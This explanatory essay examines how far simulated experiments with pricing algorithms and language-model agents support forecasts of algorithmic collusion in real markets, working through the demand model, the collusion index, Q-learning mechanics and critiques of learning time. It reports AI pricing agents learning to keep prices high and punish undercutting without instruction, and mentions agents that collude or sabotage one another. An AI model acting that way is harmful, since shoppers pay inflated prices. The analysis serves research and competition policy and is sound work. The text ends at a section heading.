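# How much should simulated multi-agent experiments shape forecasts about deployed AI?

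## What these experiments are and what a forecast needs from them

In a simulated multi-agent experiment, two or more AI agents interact in an artificial environment that researchers have built. An AI agent here means any program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It may be a small learning algorithm that only sets prices, or a large language model with a memory and software tools. Researchers have put such agents into artificial markets, workplaces and towns, and have reported that the agents collude, conform or sabotage one another. It is harder to establish how well those reports predict behaviour in deployment, where firms or people use AI systems whose actions have real consequences.

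Pricing is the clearest case. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) placed two pricing programs in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to cooperate and they could not communicate, yet both learned to charge well above the competitive level. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the rivals keep prices high without an agreement.

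A regulator reading that result would have to decide what it implies about real shops. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition regulator, is in roughly this position. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) cites six sets of authors for theory, experiments and simulations that support concern about algorithmic collusion, but only two for studies of real markets, and it describes the field as young and without an overall consensus. The CMA is nonetheless already screening markets for algorithmic collusion and advising firms to test how the wording of a prompt affects any pricing tool they build on a language model. A regulator that relies too heavily on simulations will pursue firms that did nothing wrong, but one that ignores simulations may miss overcharging that leaves no trace of an agreement. Calvano and colleagues thought their findings should "probably ring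 an alarm bell" for competition policy, and in the same conclusion they asked for more research on whether the findings hold outside their model.

### The parts of an experiment

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, divides a multi-agent simulation into an environment that responds to the agents' actions, the agents, the channels that connect them, and any guardrails or monitoring the researchers add. Whoever builds the simulation has to set the rules, the payoffs, what each agent sees and how long the run lasts.

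*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows how specific these choices are. Four language models run four competing firms for 200 periods. In each period, every firm sets a price and then sees its profit. Each model receives the unit cost, a permitted price range of 0 to 5, and a fixed instruction to maximise long-run profit. It also gets a table of all four firms' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 20 periods. Its only other memory is a plan and an "insight" that it wrote the period before, each at most 40 words long. It is not given the formula that turns prices into sales or told when the game will end. The firms cannot exchange messages.

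A real shop could differ on every one of these points. Its software might have access to stock levels but only some of its rivals' prices, and a manager might overrule it. Any of these design choices can therefore make a forecast wrong.

### Stand-ins for people, and agents studied as themselves

Researchers run these simulations to learn about people or about AI agents, and the same set-up can serve either purpose. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes the attraction for studying people as a laboratory without recruitment costs, where language models play the citizens or consumers and social scientists infer what a human population might do. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that populations of interacting agents deserve study in their own right because such agents increasingly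 deal with one another in shared settings.

People often confuse experiments that use language models to stand in for humans with experiments that study the models themselves. The distinction matters because an objection that invalidates one may not affect the other. Suppose the language models in a simulated town agree with one another far more readily than human neighbours would. That is a flaw if the town is used to forecast an election, but it is a useful finding for a bank about to let a dozen copies of the same model review loan applications.

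Language models have a mixed record at best as stand-ins for people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) concludes that how well they substitute for humans depends on the level examined, and that simulations cannot currently replace experiments with human subjects. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticizes the field's habit of treating a plausible transcript as evidence of realism. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 recent studies. It finds real value in serious games and some in exploratory modelling, where the aim is to generate hypotheses, but concludes that precise numerical forecasting with unconstrained language models is methodologically unsupported.

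Little of this counts directly against studies of AI agents as themselves. Lee's four firms ran on inexpensive commercial models from four providers, which a shop could also buy access to. In such a study, the model may be exactly the one deployed, and only the environment is artificial.

That is a real advantage, but smaller than it looks, because a model is only part of an agent. Reid and colleagues warn that group behaviour can be highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers specify the agents, so anyone who rewords a prompt or adds a software tool is effectively testing a different agent. They advise testing agents in the configuration the organisation will deploy. Lee's prompt is a researcher's, and a vendor's product would give the same model different instructions and data.

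Some experiments fall in between, using AI agents to stand in for other AI agents. Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method that builds up a table of estimated long-run payoffs by trial and error. They chose it partly because it is popular among computer scientists and easy to interpret, and they acknowledged that little is known about the software that firms actually use. A forecast that starts from their result has to extrapolate both from the artificial market to a real one and from a textbook algorithm to whatever the vendor sells.

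### Kinds of validity and strengths of claim

Social scientists distinguish between internal and external validity. A finding is internally valid if what the researchers varied caused the difference they saw in that experiment. External validity is the degree to which the finding also holds for different people, settings, treatments and outcomes, as described in EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a methods guide from a network of political scientists. Breen and Pan (2026), in *Bringing External Validity into Sociological Research*, observe that the social sciences have recently given external validity much less attention than internal validity.

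Simulations tend to be strong on internal validity. A researcher can rerun the same market a thousand times, alter one number and see what changes, which no regulator can do with a real market. The same control makes external validity doubtful. Reid and colleagues list simplifications that make testing feasible but also create blind spots: few available actions, a toy scenario, a brief run, and tidy inputs where a deployed agent would face messy ones.

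The obvious remedy is more realism, usually discussed as ecological validity, which is roughly how closely an experiment resembles the natural setting. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace the term to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it narrowly for the correlation between a sensory cue and an object in the environment. They show that later writers have stretched it to cover almost any complaint about artificial experiments, and they advise researchers to name the context of interest instead of appealing to "the real world". For example, one could compare a simulation feature by feature with "towns with two petrol stations, both running software that reprices every hour".

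Realism doesn't guarantee external validity. Reid and colleagues point out that adding detail to a simulation can make it more like real systems in general but harder to calibrate to any one of them.

How valid a study needs to be depends on what its readers want to conclude from it. Claims that something can happen, that it happens often, and that it will happen in a particular setting each require different evidence.

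**It can happen.** A result of this strength is a proof of concept. It shows that something can happen under stated conditions, but not how often it does. Calvano and colleagues call their own work a proof of concept. *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation* (Chow, 1987) defends artificial experiments on this ground, building on the psychologist Douglas Mook's distinction between "what can happen" and "what does happen". An experiment that tests a theory need not look like the thing the theory is about. If someone holds that pricing programs cannot learn to collude unless a human tells them to, a single simulated market where they learn to collude without being told refutes the claim, however little it resembles a real market.

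A claim that something happens often needs a denominator. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters, so they can say with some precision how often high prices emerge in that game with those settings. Their figure doesn't measure what share of real markets resemble the game. Holleman and colleagues recount Brunswik's demanding solution, which was to sample situations from the environment of interest, just as a pollster samples people. By that standard, 1,000 sessions of one duopoly count as a sample of one situation.

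A forecast about a particular market claims that something will happen there, and even excellent evidence from elsewhere may not support that claim. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright illustrates this with school class sizes in *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'*. Well-conducted randomised trials in Tennessee found that smaller classes improved reading scores. California then cut its class sizes almost in half, and scores barely changed. The widely accepted explanation is that California made the change within about a year and could not find twice as many teachers and classrooms that quickly without a sharp drop in quality. Smaller classes may well have helped in California too, with worse teaching cancelling the gain.

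Cartwright connects "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us" through stable tendencies, which are pushes that a cause keeps exerting even where other forces offset them. A tendency is different from a frequency. For example, pricing agents might push prices upward in every market they enter, while observed prices hardly change because a new competitor keeps undercutting them. Someone forecasting for a given market therefore needs reasons to think that the push seen in the simulation will persist there, and also needs to know what else affects prices in that market. A simulation can help supply the reasons, but identifying the other influences requires knowledge of the market itself.

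### The pricing game and the collusion index

Much of the evidence on collusion comes from one game, which Calvano and colleagues set up for learning algorithms and which later researchers, Lee among them, took over for language models. In each period all firms set their prices at once. Shoppers then divide themselves among the products and the option of buying nothing, according to a logit formula, a standard device in economics for turning differences in value into shares of customers. With two firms, the share that buys from firm 1 is

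q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of each product and a₀ is the value of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the products seem to shoppers. When μ is close to zero, a firm that cuts its price slightly takes nearly all of its rival's customers. Firm 1's profit is (p₁ − c) × q₁, where c is the cost of a unit. In the standard duopoly, a = 2, c = 1, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0.

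Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, or Nash price, no firm can gain in a single round by changing its own price while its rivals keep theirs. With identical firms, this price solves p − c = μ/(1 − q), which gives about 1.47. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit and solves p − c = μ/(1 − 2q), which gives about 1.93. The two conditions differ because a single firm that raises its price loses some shoppers to its rival and others who decide to buy nothing, while a joint owner of both firms loses only those who buy nothing. About 6% of shoppers buy nothing at the competitive price, and 27% at the monopoly price.

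When both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.93, either can gain by undercutting the other. If one cuts its price to 1.66, its profit rises from 0.337 to about 0.412, and its rival's falls to about 0.200, which is less than either would earn under ordinary competition. Since undercutting is profitable in a single round, prices that stay high over many rounds need an explanation.

To measure how high they stay, researchers use the collusion index:

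Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at full monopoly. If both firms charge 1.80, e^((2 − 1.80)/0.25) is about 2.226, so each firm sells to 2.226/(2.226 + 2.226 + 1) = 0.408 of the shoppers and earns 0.80 × 0.408 = 0.3266. The competitive and monopoly profits are 0.2229 and 0.3375, so Δ = (0.3266 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.1037/0.1146, or about 0.905. The table gives the same calculation for other prices, along with a price index that measures how far the price has risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level.

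| Price both firms charge | Share of shoppers per firm | Profit per firm | Price index | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.435 | 0.304 | 0.502 | 0.709 |
| 1.80 | 0.408 | 0.327 | 0.724 | 0.905 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 0.365 | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.40 | 0.144 | 0.201 | 2.051 | −0.188 |

At a price of 1.80, the firms are about 72% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price but have captured about 90% of the extra profit. Profit is nearly flat around its peak, so moving from 1.80 to the monopoly price raises the price by 7% but profit by only 3%. A Δ of 0.7 is fairly close to monopoly in profit, but in this duopoly it corresponds to prices only about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. A regulator who cares about what shoppers pay should therefore ask for the prices as well as Δ.

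The bottom row shows that firms pricing far enough above the monopoly level lose so many customers that Δ turns negative, as it would if they sold below the competitive price. Lee reports a price index beside Δ to distinguish the two cases. Small positive values also need careful interpretation, because the programs in the original experiment could choose among only 15 prices, none of them exactly competitive. Calvano and colleagues calculate that settling on the nearest available price above the competitive one would by itself give a Δ of about 0.12.

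A high Δ does not establish collusion either. Calvano and colleagues use that word only for high prices that firms sustain by punishing whoever undercuts them, and two programs that had merely failed to learn how to compete could produce the same Δ.

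## Pricing experiments with Q-learning algorithms

The programs that Calvano and colleagues put into the pricing game start with no information about costs, shoppers or each other. They learn to charge high prices using only a table of numbers, a rule for updating it, and an instruction to charge a random price now and then.

### How a Q-learning seller sets its price

Each row of the table is a state, meaning a situation the program treats as distinct, and each column is a price it can charge. In the standard experiment, the program's memory covers one period, so a state is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

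Each cell holds Q(s, p), the program's current estimate of the total profit it will earn if it charges price p in state s and does as well as it can from then on. The estimate discounts later profit by a factor δ of 0.95 per period, so one unit of profit earned next period is worth 0.95 units today.

After each period the program observes its profit π and the new state s′, and changes a single cell:

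new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in row s′]

The learning rate α is the weight given to the latest experience. At 0 the program would learn nothing, and at 1 each cell's value would depend only on the most recent visit to that cell.

Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last period. In that row of one firm's table, the estimate for charging 1.62 is 6.40 and the estimate for staying at 1.78 is 6.38, so undercutting looks slightly better. The firm charges 1.62 while its rival stays at 1.78, and earns 0.355 instead of the 0.323 it would have made by matching. But suppose the best number in the row for the new state is only 6.00, because a rival that had just lost customers has tended to cut its own price next. With α = 0.15, the new estimate for undercutting is

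0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 5.440 + 0.908 = 6.348

The price 1.78 now has the highest number in the row, so the program will charge it the next time it reaches this state, unless it is experimenting. The rule contains no term for the rival's profit. Undercutting used to have the highest number, which fell below the number for 1.78 only because poor results tended to follow undercutting.

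A program that always picked the highest number would never find out about prices it had not tried. So it picks one of the 15 prices at random with probability ε, which falls over time as ε = e^(−βt), where t counts periods. If β is 0.00001, the program chooses at random 37% of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 1% of the time after 500,000. During this time, each program is learning about a rival that keeps changing. Mathematicians have proved that a lone Q-learner in a stable environment eventually finds the best policy, but there is no such general guarantee when two learn at once.

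Calvano and colleagues therefore had to check for stability during each session. They ended a session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row, or after a billion periods otherwise. Nearly all sessions stabilized before reaching that limit.

### How high the prices went

The 15 prices were evenly spaced from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25, and 100 rates at which exploration faded. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations in this grid. The average Δ lay between 0.70 and 0.90 across the grid, so the result does not depend on a particular choice of settings. At the midpoint of the grid, sessions took about 850,000 periods to settle, and elsewhere they took from 400,000 to several million. Critics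 have objected that no real shop could wait that long.

The closer analysis used one combination, α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, for which Δ averaged 0.85. If both firms charged the same price, that Δ would mean a price of about 1.77, or 20% above the competitive price. The full monopoly price would be 31% above the competitive price.

Few sessions looked like that average. In 28% of sessions, both firms ended up charging the same constant price. In another 37%, each firm held a constant price but the two prices differed. In the rest, prices cycled, usually between two values. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda (2026) objects to summarising such simulations by average prices and profits, since game theory itself predicts many possible outcomes. The spread also matters for forecasting, because regulators deal with individual markets, which may differ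 from the average.

### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran two checks to rule out poor learning as the cause of high prices. They had in mind a 2008 study by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms restricted output, and so raised prices, even when the programs had no memory. A program without memory cannot punish a rival for its past actions, so that result is hard to call collusion.

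As a check, Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that collusion needs. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, so that the programs gave much less weight to future profit, Δ fell from above 0.80 to 0.16. Δ was also small when the programs had no memory, only a little above the 0.12 that the coarse price grid can produce by itself. Programs that could not gain from collusion priced almost competitively, which is evidence that the high prices were not simply a failure to learn competitive pricing.

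The better-known check is the forced price cut. Once two programs had settled, the researchers made one of them charge, for a single period, whatever price would earn it the most in that period. The other program kept following its table, and the first went back to following its own in the next period.

In sessions where both firms had been charging 1.78, a forced price cut by one firm led its rival to lower its own price by about 13% on average, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The firm that had cut also priced low in that period, although its rival's last price had been high. Both firms then raised their prices back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first firm's discounted profit by 3–4%, and more than 95% of such cuts lost money. After a small forced cut, both firms charged even less than the cut price before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue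 that this overshooting is consistent with punishment, because a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to overshoot.

Calvano and colleagues use the word "collusion" only for high prices backed by punishment, so whether it applies depends on this test. The distinction also matters in practice, because firms will presumably replace software that sets high prices only because it is poor. But if prices are high because undercutting does not pay, a firm with better software would have no reason to undercut either, and the high prices could last.

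Dorner (2021), in the sceptical review *Algorithmic collusion*, argues that answering a price cut with a price cut is not enough to show collusion, since competing firms do that every day. A reply that sacrifices some of the firm's own short-term profit would be strong evidence of an attempt to collude. By that standard, the averages above are ambiguous. Under the demand formula, a firm whose rival charges 1.74 maximises its profit for that period by charging about 1.59, so a reply of 1.54 is harsher than short-term self-interest would justify. If the rival charges 1.51, the most profitable reply is about 1.49, so 1.54 is milder than ordinary competition.

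The most direct challenge to the test came in October 2026 from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning firms in the same market, repeated the forced price cut, and confirmed the pattern. The rival's price fell in all but 11 pairs, 98% of pairs returned to their earlier prices or cycle, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%. When they instead forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price dropped in 960 pairs, much as it had after a cut, and then recovered. Discouraging undercutting does not obviously require a price war after a price rise, though theory does allow a scheme that includes one.

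Their explanation is that once learning stops, two fixed tables determine every future price from the last pair of prices. In each of 914 pairs of algorithms, all 225 possible price pairs eventually led to the same resting point, so prices were bound to return there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same thing in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as robust cooperation. Training still accounts for part of the pattern, since algorithm pairs with randomly filled tables returned only 70% of the time and took about 14 periods, compared with five for trained pairs.

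Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan against each frozen rival, which could include several price cuts in a row. It beat the learned behaviour by 17.5% on average, and by 10.4% in five pairs trained under the original stopping rule. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half their sessions were in equilibrium, meaning that neither program could do better against the other along the path prices actually followed, and that the average program gave up only 0.2% of its profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the 0.2% as the gain from changing one price and then returning to the old table, which would explain most of the gap between the two studies.

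If they are right, prices stay high in these markets partly because neither program ever tries the strategy that would lower them. The replication also produced high prices, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. But it becomes less certain how long such prices would last against a rival with better software.

### Firms that take turns

Two shops' computers are unlikely to change prices at the same instant. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018, last revised 2020), Klein therefore had two Q-learning firms take turns setting prices, with each price lasting two periods. The products are identical, so the cheaper firm takes the whole market. Costs are zero and demand is 1 − p, so the monopoly price is 0.5. Each firm chooses among seven prices from 0 to 1, and the state is the rival's current price, which gives a Q-table with 49 cells.

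Since each price lasts two periods, the bracket in the update rule becomes

π now + δ × π next period + δ² × highest Q in row s′

where the second profit depends on how the rival has moved in the meantime.

After 500,000 periods of learning, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached what Klein counts as a collusive equilibrium, in which profits are above the competitive benchmark and neither firm can improve on its strategy given the other's. In 241 of these runs, both firms had settled on the monopoly price. When Klein forced one firm to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices spiralled downward, leaving that firm worse off, then jumped back up within a few periods.

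Klein's equilibrium check compares each program's strategy with the best possible plan against its rival, including plans that exploit the rival in situations that normally never arise. It is therefore close to the tougher test that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran. In this very small market, two-thirds of runs passed Klein's check, but with 25 prices instead of seven, almost none did. Most runs then ended in cycles in which the firms gradually undercut each other until one raised its price sharply. The same firm always made the increase, while its rival profited from waiting. This sawtooth pattern resembles one that economists have documented in petrol markets. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, so prices remained high with the finer choice of prices, but most of the evidence that stable strategies supported them disappeared.

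Strictly alternating price changes are as artificial as perfectly simultaneous ones. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) had each firm reprice at its own random times and varied the probability that both would reprice at once. Collusion fell as that probability fell. The drop was small when a program could see its rival's current price, but when it knew only the rival's average price since its own last change, the programs colluded only when their repricing was highly synchronized.

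These models lead to opposing policy recommendations. Klein suggests that forcing firms to update simultaneously would prevent collusion in the alternating market, provided the programs cannot react to past prices. Conjeaud and colleagues recommend adding random noise to update times, and warn that simultaneous updates combined with transparent prices raise the risk of collusion. Each recommendation may be sound within its own model. A regulator would need to know what information is available to the software in the actual market, and when the software acts, before choosing either.

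### Changing the market

Supporters of the original result cite its robustness to changes in the market. Most of the evidence comes from further runs by Calvano and colleagues, who changed one feature of the set-up at a time. The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up study in which firms cannot observe their rivals' choices.

| Change | Δ without it | Δ with it |
|---|---|---|
| Three firms instead of two | 0.85 | 0.64 |
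| Four firms | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| One firm's unit cost is half the other's | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| One firm's unit cost is a quarter of the other's | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Random demand, smaller shocks | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| A firm enters and leaves at random | 0.85 | below 0.60 |
| Rival's output hidden, smaller demand shocks | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Rival's output hidden, larger demand shocks | 0.84 | 0.72 |

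Δ falls with three or four firms partly because learning is harder, as the table grows from 3,375 cells with two firms to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. When Calvano and colleagues gave three firms more time to explore and a lower learning rate, Δ recovered to nearly 0.75. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common between two sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four, although some later experiments found more of it.

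Werner (2025) put human sellers in the same simulated markets as self-learning algorithms, a direct comparison that Calvano and colleagues did not have. In two-firm markets, prices stayed level or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three firms, algorithms weakened competition only if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. The comparison matters for a forecast because the effect of adopting pricing software is the difference between the resulting prices and those people would have charged, which are not always competitive.

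Unequal costs normally make tacit collusion harder, since the firms have to settle both the price level and who gets most of the business. The programs still kept Δ above 0.70 when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, and unequal demand gave similar results. The less efficient firm received a disproportionate share of the gain. Joint profit is highest when the lower-cost firm sells more, so this division reduces it. Calvano and colleagues attribute the fall in Δ to the division rather than to a failure to coordinate.

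Random entry and exit weakened collusion the most. The outsider stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, so the market changed infrequently. Even so, fewer than 10% of sessions reached equilibrium, punishments were mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. Prices remained well above the competitive level, but the deterrent to undercutting that was supposed to keep them there was largely gone. For forecasts about a market that sellers can join easily, this result is a better starting point than the headline figure of 0.85.

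Many firms cannot see what their rivals are doing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) modelled this in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, using two firms that choose how much to produce and then see only the market price. A low price might mean that the rival has produced more or that demand is weak. The programs learned to raise output whenever the price fell, with larger increases after larger falls, and then to cut it back gradually, so price wars broke out after weak demand as well as after cheating.

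The drop from 0.84 to 0.76 understates the effect of hiding the rival's output. A program that tracks only the price has a smaller table, with 555 cells, which raised Δ to 0.90 when demand was steady. Adding random demand then lowered Δ by 13.4 points, compared with 4.4 points when rivals' output was visible. The difference of about 9 points is the authors' estimate of the effect of poor information alone, and it roughly doubles with the larger shocks. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021), the journal version, limits the finding to programs that have enough time to complete their learning.

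Fluctuating costs raise a related problem, which the original paper left open. If one firm's costs fall and stay low for a while, it has a legitimate reason to charge less, but its rival sees only the price cut and cannot tell whether to punish it. Calvano and colleagues thought this might make collusion difficult to sustain. Ballestero (2026) has since studied fluctuating costs, and Conjeaud and colleagues list that work among extensions that point towards robustness.

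The robustness checks are persuasive about each feature separately, but the authors note that they tested their extensions one at a time. A real market may have four sellers with different costs, uncertain demand and occasional entry, all at once. Adding up the losses in the table would not give Δ for that market, because each extra complication also enlarges the algorithms' table of states and makes learning harder.

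### What the authors claimed

Calvano and colleagues concluded that Q-learning programs "systematically learn to collude" in their simulated markets. The evidence for high prices in those markets is very strong, but the evidence for punishment that looks deliberate is now in dispute. The researchers were much more cautious about the real world, where they called algorithmic collusion "more than a remote theoretical possibility". One of their caveats is that every competitor ran the same kind of program. Coordination may be easier between two copies of one method than between products from different vendors, and they called for tests with mixed competitors.

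Klein makes narrower claims. Klein also treats Q-learning as a proof of concept and thinks it unlikely that any firm prices with Q-learning alone, because the algorithm needs long and costly experimentation and may have to relearn when the market changes. Klein concludes that autonomous collusion is possible in principle and asks competition authorities to investigate whether it happens, citing a study of German petrol stations as a reason to do so.

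In these experiments, programs with no means of communicating repeatedly arrived at high prices. In Klein's small market, they often did so with strategies that neither program could improve on. These results settle the argument with several economists who had maintained that firms cannot realistically agree on which high price to charge, and on how to defend it, without some form of illegal communication. The reruns also showed what makes the effect stronger or weaker in the model, but they did not measure how many real markets contain programs like these.

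Both papers propose a use for simulation that depends less on textbook software. An authority that suspects collusion could obtain the firms' pricing programs, run them in a model of that industry, and make one program cut its price to see how the others respond. No such test was possible with human managers. Given the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the authority would be wise to force a price rise as well.

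## Learning speed and the size of the state space

A Q-learning program learns slowly because it updates only one cell of its table per period. Critics of the pricing experiments most often object that no firm could wait for the learning to finish.

### Counting cells and years

If n firms each choose among m prices, and each program remembers the last k periods, the table has m^(nk) states and m^(nk+1) cells. The standard duopoly has 225 states and 3,375 cells. Remembering one more period multiplies the table's size by 225, and so does adding two more firms.

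*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) gives a rough way to estimate how long this takes. A program that always priced at random would need 3,375 × 20 = 67,500 periods to visit each cell of the standard table 20 times on average. The table below applies the same rule to larger markets and assumes one price change an hour.

| Market (15 prices per product) | States | Cells | Time for 20 visits per cell |
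|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, one-period memory | 225 | 3,375 | 8 years |
| Three firms, one-period memory | 3,375 | 50,625 | 116 years |
| Four firms, one-period memory | 50,625 | 759,375 | 1,700 years |
| Two firms, two-period memory | 50,625 | 759,375 | 1,700 years |
| Two firms with two products each, one-period memory | 50,625 | 11,390,625 | 26,000 years |
| Two firms, three-period memory | 11,390,625 | 170,859,375 | 390,000 years |

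A program may not need to know every cell, since many price combinations rarely come up once prices settle. In another respect, the yardstick underestimates the learning time. A program can't learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, because the rival's next price doesn't depend on anything the program does. Both programs therefore need a long stretch in which they experiment only occasionally. This is part of the reason the sessions run by Calvano and colleagues took about 850,000 periods at the midpoint of their settings.

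A million hourly periods last about 114 years. At the exploration rate Calvano and colleagues used for their closer analysis, each program would still choose more than half its prices at random after 19 years.

### How short a period can be

A period in the model need not last an hour. With a new price every second, a million periods would pass in under 12 days. But Frick argues that a period must be long enough for shoppers to respond to the new price and for the firm to see the resulting profit.

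The demand formula hides this constraint because it gives the exact share of shoppers who buy at each price. Suppose instead that shoppers arrive one at a time and buy with the probabilities in the formula. If the rival charges 1.78, a firm earns an average of 0.355 per shopper by charging 1.62, and 0.323 by matching the rival. But each shopper earns it either 0.62 or nothing at the lower price, and either 0.78 or nothing at the higher one. The firm would need about 940 shoppers at each price for the gap between the two averages to be twice its standard error. With 1,000 shoppers a day, this one comparison would take nearly two days, however many periods the firm divided those days into.

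Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, notes that Amazon's interface for sellers allowed at most 30 price updates an hour. At that rate, 850,000 periods would take more than three years, whereas a 2016 study of Amazon that Hettich cites found that the average product stayed on sale for 15 to 30 days.

Short periods also make a discount factor δ of 0.95 unrealistic, because no firm is that impatient. A δ of 0.95 is reasonable if a period is a year, since it corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%. If a period is an hour, profit one week away is worth only 0.0002 of the same profit today, and the discount factor for a whole year is about 10⁻¹⁹⁵.

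An hourly δ that matched a 5% annual interest rate would be about 0.999994. The cells hold the discounted sum of all future profit, so for firms at the monopoly price their values would rise from about 7 to more than 50,000, while the gain from undercutting once would still be a few hundredths. Frick warns of numerical problems with such large entries.

### Profits that arrive too late

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, built the most detailed version of the objection around discounting. They asked how far ahead a firm has any reason to look, and defined an effective horizon

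T = log(π_min / (1000 × π_max)) / log δ

rounded up to a whole period. Here π_min and π_max are the lowest and highest profits a firm can make in one period. Everything the firm earns after T adds at most 0.1% to its discounted total. In the standard duopoly the two profits are 0.0911 and 0.4270, so with δ = 0.95 the horizon is 165 periods. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed at least 400,000 periods to settle.

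During those first 165 periods, the programs choose almost every price at random. Random pricing earns 0.280 per period, more than the competitive profit of 0.223, because most of the 15 permitted prices are above the competitive price. When den Boer and colleagues centred the permitted prices on the competitive price, random pricing earned only 0.172. So any gain that such an impatient firm would notice comes from the researchers' choice of permitted prices.

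A more patient firm looks further ahead, and at δ = 0.99998 its horizon is more than 400,000 periods. But den Boer and colleagues found that Δ falls as δ gets very close to 1. They suggest that the values in the table then have too far to rise before exploration fades.

To see why learning can't simply be hurried, they reduced the game to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. Each firm then has only 16 possible strategies, few enough to check every pair. Three strategies can form an equilibrium when both firms use them:

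- always charge the competitive price
- "grim trigger", which charges the monopoly price until someone undercuts and the competitive price forever after
- "win-stay, lose-shift", which charges the monopoly price whenever both firms charged the same price last period, and the competitive price otherwise

The two collusive strategies are equilibria only once random pricing is rare enough. Grim trigger requires the exploration rate to fall below 51.5%, which took 6,633 periods in the simulations. Win-stay, lose-shift requires it to fall below 29.2%, which took 12,308 periods. Even then, two programs that had learned to compete could discover the benefits of a shared high price only by both trying it in the same period. The chance of that was about 2% per period at first and less than 0.01% by period 40,000.

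Of 1,000 runs, 41% settled on win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% settled on grim trigger, and 53% ended in strategies that were not in equilibrium. Faster learning made collusion rarer. The share of runs that reached either collusive equilibrium fell from 46% to 16% when exploration faded ten times as quickly, and to 1% when it faded a hundred times as quickly.

Den Boer and colleagues also doubt that a firm would choose Q-learning. They tested it against Exp3, a standard method that gradually favours the prices that have earned most. They set δ = 0.9999, which suits a firm that reprices daily at an interest rate of 3.7%, and computed a version of Δ from discounted profits. Two Q-learners each scored 0.49. When one firm switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner fell to 0.26. Slow exploration probably explains much of the loss, as the Q-learner would still choose about 71% of its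 prices at random at the end of the effective horizon.

Den Boer and colleagues concluded in 2022 that warnings to competition authorities were premature. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. It also points out that the competitors in these experiments run the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which suggests an explicit cartel agreement. It advises that agencies have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use software to carry out a cartel agreement or someone has coded the software to collude. Den Boer and colleagues still expect that someone can build well-performing algorithms that learn to collude, and they cite two attempts.

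The figure of 165 periods is less damaging than it looks because it depends on a δ of 0.95, which makes sense only for periods of about a year. For a firm that reprices hourly and faces a 5% interest rate, the same formula gives a horizon of about 1.4 million periods, which is longer than the learning takes. But the profits would be a century away and the firm would have to price badly in the meantime, which would put it off.

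The horizon also measures what matters to the firm, which may not be what matters to a regulator. A firm might install pricing software only to save staff time, without considering collusion. If prices rose years later, shoppers would pay them whether or not the firm had counted on the gain. The time that learning takes is therefore a better reason for a regulator to relax than the firm's discounting of later profits.

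### Training before launch

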